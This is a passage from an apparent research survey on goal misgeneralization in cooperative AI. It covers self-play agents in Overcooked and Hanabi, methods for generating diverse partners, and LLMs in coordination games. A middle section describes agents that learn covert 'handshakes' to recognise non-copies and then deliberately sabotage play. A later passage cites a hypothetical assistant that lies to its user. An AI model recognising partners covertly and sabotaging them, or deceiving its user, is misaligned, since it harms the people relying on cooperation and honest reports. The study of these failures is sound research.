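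The agent's goal with a new partner is less clear. "Deliver soup while walking clockwise" describes the agent in Coordination Ring fairly well and takes skill to pursue, but it differs from the intended goal only in how the agent delivers soup, since the agent still delivers it whenever the person gives way. The agent waiting at the top pot does not achieve even a substitute goal while it waits. As with Hanabi, it seems more natural to say that the agent still has the goal of delivering soup but mispredicts what its partner will do, and the planner shows that such an error would be enough to cause the failure.

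Training didn't include a partner who walked the other way, chose the other pot or stood in the path for a while. If an agent always walks clockwise, meeting someone who walks anticlockwise would show whether it had learned the intended goal or only a convention. A copy with the same habit never creates that situation. Generating more kitchens changes the loop they walk around but doesn't make the copy walk anticlockwise.

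## Agents that recognise a stranger and play to lose

Separate self-play runs may never produce a partner that walks the other way around a kitchen. Researchers have therefore tried to create such partners by rewarding agents for playing well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. Some of these agents learn new conventions, but others learn to recognise a partner that isn't a copy and then play to lose.

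### The objective and the handshake

CoMeDi, a method introduced by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trains agents one at a time. If D is the set of agents trained so far, the basic objective for a new agent πₙ is to maximize

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha\max_{\pi^*\in D}J(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the agent's self-play score. The second is its cross-play score with the most compatible earlier agent, and α sets how heavily that score is penalised. When α is 1, the difference is how many more points a future partner who plays like πₙ would earn with πₙ than with that earlier agent.

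Sarkar and colleagues prefer this to rewarding agents just for acting differently. Two pairs of cooks can take different routes around a kitchen and still perform just as well after swapping partners, so that difference is not worth training for.

An agent can also lower its cross-play score without finding a new way to play. In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, a cook starts by putting a plate down in an odd place, a move they call a handshake. If the partner is a copy of the cook, it picks up the plate and the two make soup as usual. A partner from an earlier training run ignores the plate and keeps fetching onions. When the first cook sees that the plate has not moved, it sabotages the game, for instance by doing nothing until time runs out.

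An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose that any sensible pair delivers 10 soups and α is 0.5. A new agent that cooks like an earlier one scores 10 − 5 = 5. An agent with a really different convention might deliver 9 soups with its copy and 2 with the earlier agent, and score 9 − 1 = 8. An agent that cooks like the earlier one but adds a handshake might lose half a soup to the detour and deliver none with the earlier agent, and score 9.5. The agent with the handshake scores highest, although it adds nothing useful to the set.

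### Mixed play

Sarkar and colleagues' remedy is to make the handshake unreliable. They add a third kind of training game, mixed play, which works as follows:

1. Choose a random moment in the game.
2. Until that moment, choose each player's moves at random from the new agent and the earlier one, and ignore the rewards.
3. From then on, let the new agent play both roles, and reward it for scoring well.

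The new agent sometimes finds the plate untouched even when its partner is a copy of itself and the reward is for making soup. Sabotage would lower its score in these cases, so it can no longer infer from an unreturned handshake whether it is rewarded for making soup or for preventing it. The full objective adds the mixed-play score, weighted by β.

Sarkar and colleagues tested different weights in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spaces, and both must move one or two spaces on each of two turns. They earn a point for landing on the same space, so a perfect score is 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The cross-play figures below come from pairing the new agent with an earlier self-play agent.

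| Weight of mixed play (β) | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed play, the agent also does worse with its own copy, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to the moves it wastes on handshakes. With too much mixed play, the new agent often plays just like the old one.

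The remedy assumes that agents lose reward by repeating a handshake. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that if agents can signal at every step without losing reward, they can identify each other again after the switch.

### Sabotage in Hanabi

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) measured sabotage directly by counting how often an agent played a card when the information already revealed to it showed that the card would not fit on any stack. Their baseline agent played with itself in three quarters of its training games. In the rest, it played with one fixed partner and the reward was inverted, so it was rewarded for losing.

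They compared this baseline with their own method, ADVERSITY, using four fixed partners: Rank Bot, Color Bot, Clone Bot and a level-5 off-belief agent. Both methods produced agents that scored about 24 with copies of themselves. The table shows how well each agent did with the partner it had been trained to differ from.

| Fixed partner | Baseline score | Baseline sabotages per game | ADVERSITY score | ADVERSITY sabotages per game |
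|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 2.36 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 0.01 | 1.14 | 2.98 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 2.17 | 7.48 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief agent | 0.00 | 2.04 | 9.07 | 0.09 |

An off-belief agent playing with its own copy makes 0.057 such plays per game through mistakes and risky bets, so ADVERSITY's rate is close to normal. The baseline's lower figure with Color Bot is misleading because colour hints seldom prove that a card is unplayable. The agent therefore plays cards it knows nothing about, which is bad play but does not count as sabotage. Overall, the baseline agents caused 2.67 of the three lives lost per game, while ADVERSITY agents caused 1.42, or about half.

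ADVERSITY builds on off-belief learning, in which an agent learns from hypothetical hands instead of the real one. At each move, with a probability that starts at 25%, the method draws a hand that would fit the game so far if the fixed partner had made all the earlier moves. It then lets that partner reply and inverts the reward. Otherwise, it draws the hand using the previous level's beliefs, lets a copy of the agent reply and rewards the agent normally. Since both cases can follow the same sequence of moves, the agent can't tell from the game so far whether it should help or harm. The probability falls to zero over successive levels, so the final agent has no incentive to play badly with any partner, but it keeps the unusual conventions of the levels below.

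These conventions are workable alternatives. One agent trained to differ from Rank Bot, which tends to give rank hints, used colour hints to mark playable cards. It scored about 2 with Rank Bot but almost 20 with Color Bot, which it had not encountered in training. The corresponding baseline agent scored about 1 or less with every partner except itself.

### Sabotage without a handshake

Hiding the partner's identity does not always work. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that CoMeDi agents trained in Cramped Room, the smallest Overcooked kitchen, scored 220 with themselves and 2 with each other. They did so poorly together because, in cross-play, they stood in front of the plate dispenser and kept their partner from finishing any soup.

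Lauffer and colleagues explain how this can happen with a one-move game. Player X picks a row, player Y picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose an earlier pair plays B and E. A new pair can play A and C, which earns 1, while both cross-play pairings earn 0. If player Y switches to D, the new pair earns only 0.9, but the cross-play pairing of B and D earns −1, so the average cross-play score falls to −0.5. With α at 0.5, the objective rises from 1 to 1.15. Choosing D is sabotage because it is worse than C whatever player X does, yet no earlier move could serve as a handshake. Mixed play could at most give the self-play score more weight here, and doubling that weight still leaves D ahead, by 2.05 to 2.

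Lauffer and colleagues therefore require each agent to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out D. In practice, each agent trains almost entirely to score well with a partner called the manipulator, which learns to steer the agent towards conventions that fail with other agents. The agent itself never benefits from a low score. In Cramped Room, agents trained this way scored 240 both with themselves and with each other, which suggests that this kitchen has few incompatible conventions. The method is about three times slower than the version without manipulators, and Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that it always produces best responses.

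Agents may be most likely to sabotage a game when it has no new conventions left. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) trained sets of eight agents to meet at any of four landmarks, in a game that ended if an agent left the area. With CoMeDi, agents left early in 9% of cross-play games on average. The first six never did so, while the eighth did in 57% of its games. With only four places to meet, the eighth may have had few other ways to be incompatible with the others. Loo and colleagues reduced the average to 1.1% by starting simulated self-play from all the positions that arise in cross-play, which covers more situations than mixed play does.

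### Competent, but trained to do it

The saboteurs are clearly competent, since an agent has to understand its hints to keep choosing cards that they rule out. They also seem to be pursuing failure, although a score near zero would not prove this, because random play scores about the same. Another game provides better evidence. Lauffer and colleagues deducted 0.1 points from both players for every step that either spent on one corner square, and a CoMeDi agent learned to collect large penalties there in cross-play. An agent that had merely stopped functioning would have no particular reason to go to that corner.

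"Score with a copy and lose with anyone else" therefore describes the behaviour well, and takes skill to achieve. But the training score rewarded much the same thing. Sarkar and colleagues do not discuss goal misgeneralization, but by Langosco and colleagues' criterion the reward was fairly clearly misspecified, because the agent does very well on the reward it trained on. The designers wanted partners with different conventions and used low cross-play scores as a proxy.

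The Hanabi baseline gained from losing only when paired with one fixed partner, yet it committed 1.57 sabotages per game with the other three. "Lose with this partner" and "lose with everyone except a copy of itself" had scored the same in training, so training did not determine how far the sabotage would extend. The spread to new partners resembles goal misgeneralization, but the definition requires correct feedback, and here the feedback had taught the agent to sabotage.

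In training without mixed play, "cooperate with a copy" and "cooperate after a returned handshake" also called for the same behaviour, because the agent never met a copy that had failed to return its handshake. Mixed play adds such encounters.

Ordinary self-play gives agents no reason to fail with strangers, and their failures usually don't look like deliberate losing. The Hanabi agent that misread a hint and played its second card made a move that would have suited its usual partner. Lauffer and colleagues found a similar failure in Cramped Room when they searched for a partner that would defeat a fixed self-play agent without sabotaging it. The agent had learned a convention in which both players walk clockwise, but the partner they found walked anticlockwise. Each waited for the other to move, and the score fell from 240 to 4.6. Sabotage produces scores almost as low, but here both agents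 were following habits that work with the right partner.

A cross-play score therefore cannot show whether an agent is working against its partner. Cui and colleagues' count is a better test, because playing a card that the rules exclude fails with any partner. They do not report this count for ordinary self-play agents paired with strangers. A rate near 0.06 for those pairs would suggest misreading, while a rate near 2 would suggest something more like sabotage.

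### Whether later agents inherit the fault

Researchers create these partners to train another agent, which is the one people would use. Sarkar and colleagues trained such agents for Overcooked by combining self-play with imitation of eight partners, then had 25 people play with them. In Coordination Ring, teams delivered 3.68 soups per game with the agent based on CoMeDi partners, 2.48 with an agent based on partners trained without mixed play, and 2.08 with a plain self-play agent. Teams with the CoMeDi agent also delivered more than teams with an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 with a separate group of eight people (p = 0.045).

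The gap between 3.68 and 2.48 could mean that the second agent had inherited handshakes, but it is unlikely to have inherited sabotage. It imitated only games that its partners had played with their own copies. A copy would normally return a handshake, so those games should contain little or no sabotage. The partners trained without mixed play were also weaker cooks, which could explain much of the gap by itself. They scored between 2.75 and 4.56 with their copies, compared with 4.92 to 5.99 for the CoMeDi partners.

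An agent that learns by playing with saboteurs for a shared reward gains nothing by sabotaging, but it would gain a lot by returning the handshake, since its partner would then cooperate. It might learn to pick up oddly placed plates, which would waste a little time when it played with a person but do no other harm. If it never discovered the handshake, it could instead learn that nothing it does with such partners matters, and it would learn little else from those games.

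Loo and colleagues' results suggest that sabotage by training partners may have little practical effect. They trained one Overcooked agent with partners from CoMeDi, one with partners from their own method, and one with partners from LIPO, an earlier method with no protection against sabotage. In the landmark task, LIPO's agents had left the area in 59% of cross-play games, though they also played poorly with their own copies. Yet the agent trained with LIPO partners averaged 5.66 dishes with unfamiliar artificial partners, while the one trained with CoMeDi partners averaged 5.11. All three agents scored similarly with 40 people. Loo and colleagues did not measure sabotage in the kitchens, so the LIPO partners there may have sabotaged too seldom to affect the agent trained with them.

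## Language models that take an arbitrary signal for the natural one

Large language models help test whether the failures of the agents so far came from a narrow range of partners. Most of those agents learned their game by playing it with copies of themselves, while language models learn mainly from text by a great many people. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, the models received only a written description of some small cooperative games, with no training on them, and the prompt explained that the aim was to do well with independently developed partners. The models still often failed to coordinate, sometimes even with a copy of themselves.

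### The payoffs in Cat and Dog

The study's main example is Cat and Dog, the small game introduced earlier with off-belief learning. Alice can signal the animal with the free light, remove the wall for a total of 5 points, or bail (end the game) for 1. Bob gains or loses 10 points by guessing, or bails for 0.5. If Bob guesses from the light alone, and p is the probability that he reads the light as Alice intends, a signal is worth

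$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

If the partner is equally likely to read the signal either way, this is 0, which is worse than removing the wall and even worse than bailing. Signalling is better only if p is above 0.75.

Bob's threshold is much lower. Once Alice has used the light, guessing is better for him than bailing if p is above 0.525. A slight preference for one reading is therefore enough to justify Bob's guess, but not Alice's decision to rely on that preference.

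### Two opposite conventions

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was inherently better and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. It took the risk anyway, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, called "light on = dog" the "natural convention", and guessed dog without considering bailing. The team lost 10 points.

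Gemini used its private code consistently, so it could coordinate with a copy of itself, but several other models had no stable code. When the researchers prompted each model 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on as Alice whichever animal they saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so no partner, not even a copy, could average more than 0.5 points with them.

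Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they bailed if the light was their only information. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a relative of Qwen3-14B with about a trillion parameters, did much worse.

More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score with itself fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, apparently because it more often imagined a convention that its partner would share. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores also fell, but by less than the uncertainty in the measurements. The newest models in the study removed the wall more often when they reasoned more:

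| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

The older GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, so GPT-5.6 Sol was a clear step backwards here.

The researchers also told the models that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. This ought to help a model with a consistent idea of the natural convention, because it could signal and earn 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light, whether it saw a cat or a dog. The two smaller models, which had removed the wall more than 95% of the time, now did so only about half the time when they saw a dog. The models seem to have become more confident that they shared a convention without having one. Perhaps a model takes the light to naturally mean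 whichever animal it sees.

### Programs that play both roles

A model that writes a program with instructions for both Alice and Bob is more comparable to self-play than a model that chooses one move at a time. Each program resembles the pair of policies that one training run produces, while choosing move by move has no close equivalent to a separate training run. The table gives average scores in Cat and Dog.

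| Model | Both roles from one program | Roles from two programs by the same model | Roles from programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

The second column of scores is rough because each model wrote only six programs, which makes three pairs. Still, the overall pattern is familiar from self-play, with programs scoring almost perfectly with themselves but averaging about −0.5 with programs by other models, even though the prompt warned that arbitrary conventions often cause such failures.

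GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro settled on nearly the same code every time, so testing either model only against its own programs would have revealed no problem. Other-Play agents in Hanabi similarly shared a preference for rank hints that caused trouble only with a partner like Color Bot.

Many programs based their code on the order of words. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", and so paired cat with "on". Others put "off" first, treating it as 0 and "on" as 1, and so paired cat with "off". Translation can reverse a rule based on alphabetical order, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

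In a longer version of the game, Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob whether a blue or a red lever is correct. Grok paired square with blue because each came first in its pair in the prompt. Gemini put the shapes in alphabetical order and paired circle with blue. DeepSeek used square to mean "same lever as before" and circle to mean "the other one". Each code has a sensible rationale, but no two are compatible.

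### Nine games and a written principle

The researchers tested Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 on nine games, pairing each model with itself. They counted a game as a failure if its score was at or below a set threshold, such as 0 in Cat and Dog. They then repeated the tests with a coordination-friendly definition added to the prompt. Such a definition is a short statement of principles that independent developers could agree to give their agents. The version the researchers wrote by hand rules out using a signal when an equivalent one would work as well, or dividing roles when the players could just as well swap them.

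| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast, failures without → with principles | GPT-5.2, failures without → with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal or reveal an animal | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Signal a lever, over ten rounds | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| The same, with permuted signals | Signal with buttons whose effect the sender cannot see | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
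| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a hidden card; one code is best | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a hidden card; two codes are equally good | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a passage with room for one | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a matching row and column | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
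| Permuted Levers | Find the same lever, over ten rounds | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

Without the principles, the study reports high failure rates in seven of the nine games, all but Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. The principles reduced failures in six games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. They also worked between models in Cat and Dog, where Alice removed the wall and the team scored 5 in all 16 pairings of four models, though each pairing played only five games. Worked examples from three other games did not achieve this. The principles' effect suggests the models could already work out the safe choice and needed a reason to prefer it.

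But failure rates and scores did not always improve together. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the players learn the correct lever after each round, so they can work out a shared code. With the principles, both models instead revealed the lever every time, and Grok's average score fell from 95.8 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 82.7 to 50. In Brittle Bridge, Grok failed more often with the principles, but its average score rose from about −150 to −16 because its failures lost far fewer points. The players often waited for each other indefinitely, which loses 1 point per turn, whereas breaking the bridge loses 1,000.

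The researchers also had GPT-5.4 revise the principles repeatedly, keeping versions that improved the programs Grok wrote for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The result was a single sentence recommending actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations. It helped Grok more than the handwritten version did across the games. But neither version improved the models' scores in a small form of Hanabi, so agreeing on a principle is not always enough in more complicated games.

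Sharing principles resembles Treutlein and colleagues' proposal that designers agree on high-level ideas but not implementation details. An advantage is that anyone can read and criticise what the agents have agreed to, which is hardly possible with a random neural network.

### When a shared habit works

Using an arbitrary code can be the right choice. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, a safe choice guarantees 8 points, while either of two codes earns 10 if both players use the same one. Programs by different models averaged 9.53, because most of the programs used action A to mean card 1 and action C to mean card 2. The handwritten principles discouraged this and lowered the average to 7.10. The two codes are equivalent under the rules, but the labels make one more obvious, so it was right to rely on partners using it.

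Such an option is called a focal point, one that stands out to everyone even though the payoffs do not single it out. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. If n players answer a question and m_j of them choose option j, the chance that two randomly chosen players agree is

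$$\mathrm{CI}=\sum_j\frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models favoured options in the middle, while people relied more on other cues. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans closed the gap.

Reasoning for longer did not help in this study either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option in the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. Models from the same family agreed much more than models from different families. This resembles the Cat and Dog programs, where a habit can look like successful coordination until a program is paired with a partner that doesn't share it.

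Evidence from full Hanabi seems to point the other way. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, replaced one player in teams of o4-mini with Grok 3 Mini, the stronger model. The mixed teams scored between the all-o4-mini average of 11.3 and the all-Grok average of 14.9, without the collapse seen in SAD agents. The researchers call this result preliminary because it involves only one pair of models.

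*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* objects that the best scores depend on a program that makes deductions for the models, and that teams keep their points after losing all their lives. The first objection does not apply to the mixed teams, because those players had to track deductions themselves. A better reason for caution may be that teams scoring between 11 and 15 have too few conventions for a clash to matter much, since off-belief agents score almost 21 in two-player Hanabi with no conventions at all.

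When the models do use conventions in Hanabi, those conventions can clash. In a small version of the game with three colours and one life, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint about 1s to point out a playable red 1. The hint also covered a yellow 1 that duplicated a card already on the stack. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would hint only useful cards, a common convention among human players. It played the yellow card first, and the game ended with a score of zero.

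Models can also form conventions by playing repeatedly. In the naming game, randomly paired members of a population each choose a word and earn a reward if their words match. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) summarises work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who found that populations of language models settle on a shared word and can develop a collective preference that the individual models did not have.

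Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute this interpretation. They argue that the results would look the same if the models had encountered such experiments in their training data, and that the game's rules favour agreement because players who match drop their other words. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) replies that dropping words is a standard part of the game, and that the collective preference appears even when individual agents start out unbiased.

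More recent results suggest that this ability varies a lot between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that two of twelve models formed no convention, while the others reached one 2 to 28 times faster than the classical mathematical model of the game. In human groups, a committed minority of 21–25% can overturn an established convention. The study could estimate this threshold for seven models, and all seven thresholds fell outside the human range. Two other models never gave up their convention. Quick agreement within a group of copies is therefore weak evidence of how readily the models would adapt to outsiders.

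### Weak reasoning or inherited habits

The Cat and Dog study attributes the failures to weak reasoning about what the partner will believe and a limited understanding of the coordination problem, including a failure to notice that no convention exists. It also observes that the models are strongly averse to giving up the 5 points. It acknowledges that its experiments do not separate these causes.

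The failed game fits this account only in part. GPT-5.2 overlooked the other reading of the light, but Gemini wrote that the code was arbitrary and that it could not be sure of its partner, and still signalled. The models' written reasoning may also be a justification for choices they would have made without it.

Another possibility is that the models learned in training to always look for a signal's natural meaning. Signals in ordinary text usually have an agreed meaning, so this habit would work almost everywhere and fail when there was no natural meaning to find. Training would then have covered too few kinds of situations, rather than too few partners. The agent that followed its guide had a similar gap in its training, because its guides had always been right.

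Later stages of training may narrow the range of partners too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* notes that providers may optimise models to work with copies of themselves, and training with simulated users could have a similar effect.

Some of the evidence favours inherited habits. Changing the labels from "on" and "off" to two colours, or translating the game into German, changed how several models played, although the payoffs stayed the same. In Hint-Guess, a game in which one player shows a card to help the other identify a target, four models gave the same hint a person would in all games of the three simpler types and in 94% of games of the hardest type. The models' reasoning about partners therefore isn't weak in general, and it works best where human habits of communication apply.

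The test with an identical partner counts against the version of this idea in which training gave each model a fixed code, because copies should then have understood each other. If the models inherited anything from training, it is more likely a tendency to treat some code as the natural one. Reasoning can apparently restrain this tendency, since Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think played much worse with reasoning turned off, and Claude Opus 5 played much better with more reasoning.

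Changing the price of removing the wall would help to separate the explanations. If the price is c, removing the wall earns 10 − c, so signalling is better only when

$$p>1-\frac{c}{20}$$

A model that overestimates how well its partner will understand the light should still change its choice with the price. If it believed p to be 0.9, for example, it would remove the wall when the price was below 2 and signal when the price was higher. A model acting from habit would signal at any price. The researchers could also ask each model to predict Bob's guess before it moved, or tell it that half of all partners read the light each way. If the model then removed the wall, its beliefs about the partner were probably at fault, but if it still signalled, correcting those beliefs would not be enough to change its behaviour.

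To find where a habit came from, researchers would need access to the training itself, so that they could give the same game to versions of the model saved before and after each stage. If the preference for signalling appeared only after a stage in which the model worked with its own copies, narrow partner coverage would again be a plausible cause. If the preference was already present after training on text alone, a lack of varied partners in later training could not have created it, though adding them might still remove it.

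## Do these failures meet the definition?

Of the six cases, only the agent that follows a bad guide clearly counts as goal misgeneralization, and it is the only one researchers have described that way. The other verdicts in the table are inferences from the two definitions, not claims by the people who studied those cases.

| Case | Was the feedback correct? | Did skills survive? | Goal that fits the behaviour | Missing from training | Verdict under Langosco and colleagues | Verdict under Shah and colleagues |
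|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a guide | Yes | Yes | Copy the guide's route | Unreliable guides | Yes | Yes, most clearly if the agent has already seen the right order |
| Lever game | Each reward was, but the average favours the wrong levers | There was no skill to lose | "Pull lever 3", which is trivial | Relabelled copies | No | No |
| Hanabi hints | Yes, for the game's score | At first, though some agents seem to lose them during a game | Score points, with a false reading of hints | Partners with other codes | Doubtful | Probably not |
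| Overcooked | Yes, for soups delivered | Mostly, in familiar kitchens | Deliver soup by a fixed route or from a fixed pot | Partners with other habits | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Sabotage | No | Yes | Score with a copy, lose with others | Copies that do not return the handshake | No, because the agent does well on its training reward | No, because training rewarded failure |
| Language models | Unknown | Partly | Use the "natural" meaning of a signal | Perhaps signals with no agreed meaning | Undecided | Undecided |

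The language models were capable of the intended behaviour in Cat and Dog, since a short written principle was enough to make them choose safely, and Shah and colleagues count a change of prompt as tuning. The models instead fail the condition that they achieve some other goal. Such a goal is harder to find, because a model that turns on the light for both animals does not even communicate with its own copy.

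### Wrong goal or wrong belief

Langosco and colleagues say that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goals to its understanding of the reward. For either player in a cooperative game, the other player is part of how the environment works. If the partner follows policy π₂ and has the history τ₂, the chance that a player's own action a₁ leads from state s to state s′ is

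$$P(s'\mid s,\tau_2,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid\tau_2)\,P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$$

A new partner changes π₂, and therefore the effects of the player's actions, but the reward stays the same. On this view, an agent that misreads a new partner has misunderstood the environment, so the failure is one of capability.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* discusses PlaNet, an agent whose design helps to locate the error more exactly. PlaNet plans with three learned models: one estimates the current state from the agent's observations, one predicts the next state, and one predicts the reward. If a Hanabi agent worked this way and took a "discard" hint to mean "play", its estimate of the current state would be wrong about which cards it held. If a cook expected an anticlockwise partner to walk clockwise, its prediction of the next state would be wrong. The reward model would not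 be at fault in either case. Most of the agents in these studies have no such separate parts, so this is only a way of interpreting their behaviour.

The distinction affects which improvements would help, as it did for the agent that followed its guide, and this is a good reason to classify the two failures separately. Giving the Overcooked planner an accurate model of its partner restored much of its score, but a saboteur would do more damage if it became better at recognising strangers.

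This distinction does not affect whether a failure meets Shah and colleagues' definition, which depends only on which task the system performs well. This is an advantage, because we could also describe several accepted examples of goal misgeneralization as false beliefs. In one of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent collects keys to open chests and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues conclude that it had learned to collect keys. But it might still have been trying to open chests, having learned in training that keys always run out first.

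In a similar example, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. It may have valued shields, or it may have acted as if more monsters would come. If the possibility of such a false belief were enough to rule out goal misgeneralization, few of the standard examples would count.

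The two explanations are easier to separate when the agent has evidence against the belief. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows she would prefer a video call but still tries to book a table and lies to her about the risk of infection. Correcting its beliefs would not help, because it already knows what she wants. The agent that follows a bad guide resembles this assistant more than the Hanabi agents do, because it observes a penalty after each mistake. A Hanabi agent that loses a life learns that the card was unplayable, but not what its partner meant by the hint.

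False beliefs can also lead an agent to choose a bad goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that plan by proposing targets and judging whether they can reach them. It argues that correcting false judgements about whether targets can be reached reduces both types of misgeneralization. Judging a target correctly depends on understanding what the agent can do, and an agent that judges better is also less likely to favour a problematic target.

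A newer definition is stricter about competence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change to the environment in question. For example, a robustly capable AI weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind" would stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from its other measurements. Under this definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable at the intended goal in training, but in new situations is robustly capable at another goal and does very badly at the intended one.

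Friedl and colleagues also cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt that a robustly capable agent must have learned the true causal workings of its environment. An agent that keeps interpreting a stranger's hints by its own conventions has not learned how this partner works, so it is not robustly capable at scoring points. This standard is demanding for a first meeting because nobody tells a Hanabi player which conventions its partner uses, whereas the weather reporter learns that its gauge has jammed. An agent that fails the standard could still count as misgeneralizing its goal if it were optimal at something else, so the answer depends on which other goals we allow.

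### A goal that fits every failure

We could say that every self-play agent has the goal "play as if with the training partner". The trouble is that a goal of this kind can fit any behaviour at all. For any policy π that always makes the same choice after the same history τ, define a reward

$$R_\pi(\tau,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(\tau)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy is optimal for this reward no matter what it does. Friedl and colleagues' definition, as stated, does not exclude such a goal. Shah and colleagues exclude it by requiring near-optimal performance on a non-trivial task, though they do not define "non-trivial".

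A more substantial version of the goal is "make moves that would score well if the partner were a copy of the agent". Like the similar goal considered for Hanabi, this takes skill to achieve, but the only way to measure success is to pair the agent with a copy again, which repeats the training score.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a useful check for a rival goal. The researchers first confirmed that their agents played capably in levels where the intended and rival goals required the same behaviour. They then scored the agents on the rival goal in levels where the two conflicted, a score they had never used in training. The results suggested that the agents were still skilled enough to pursue the rival goal. A similar check in Hanabi would need a result other than points that a self-play agent reliably brings about with strangers, and no such result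 is apparent in the published scores.

The comparison between agents and devices is another way to test whether attributing a goal to a system helps explain its behavior. Langosco and colleagues took it from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which begins with three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, which would not explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A computer that plays games is at the other extreme. For example, the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is very complicated to describe as a mechanism, but easy to describe as something that wants to win.

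An agent in the lever game resembles the thermostat, since "pull lever 3" is equally simple as a rule and as a goal. A Hanabi agent is more like AlphaGo's network, but the simple goal that explains most of its moves is the intended one, scoring points. Its conventions, such as discarding the first card after a certain hint, look more like mechanical rules than goals. So this comparison does not clearly favour attributing a rival goal to the Hanabi agent.

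Orseau and colleagues tested the idea by moving a triangle around a small maze with four balloons, the only goals they considered. The table gives the negative log probability of each path under the two explanations, so a lower figure again means a better fit.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
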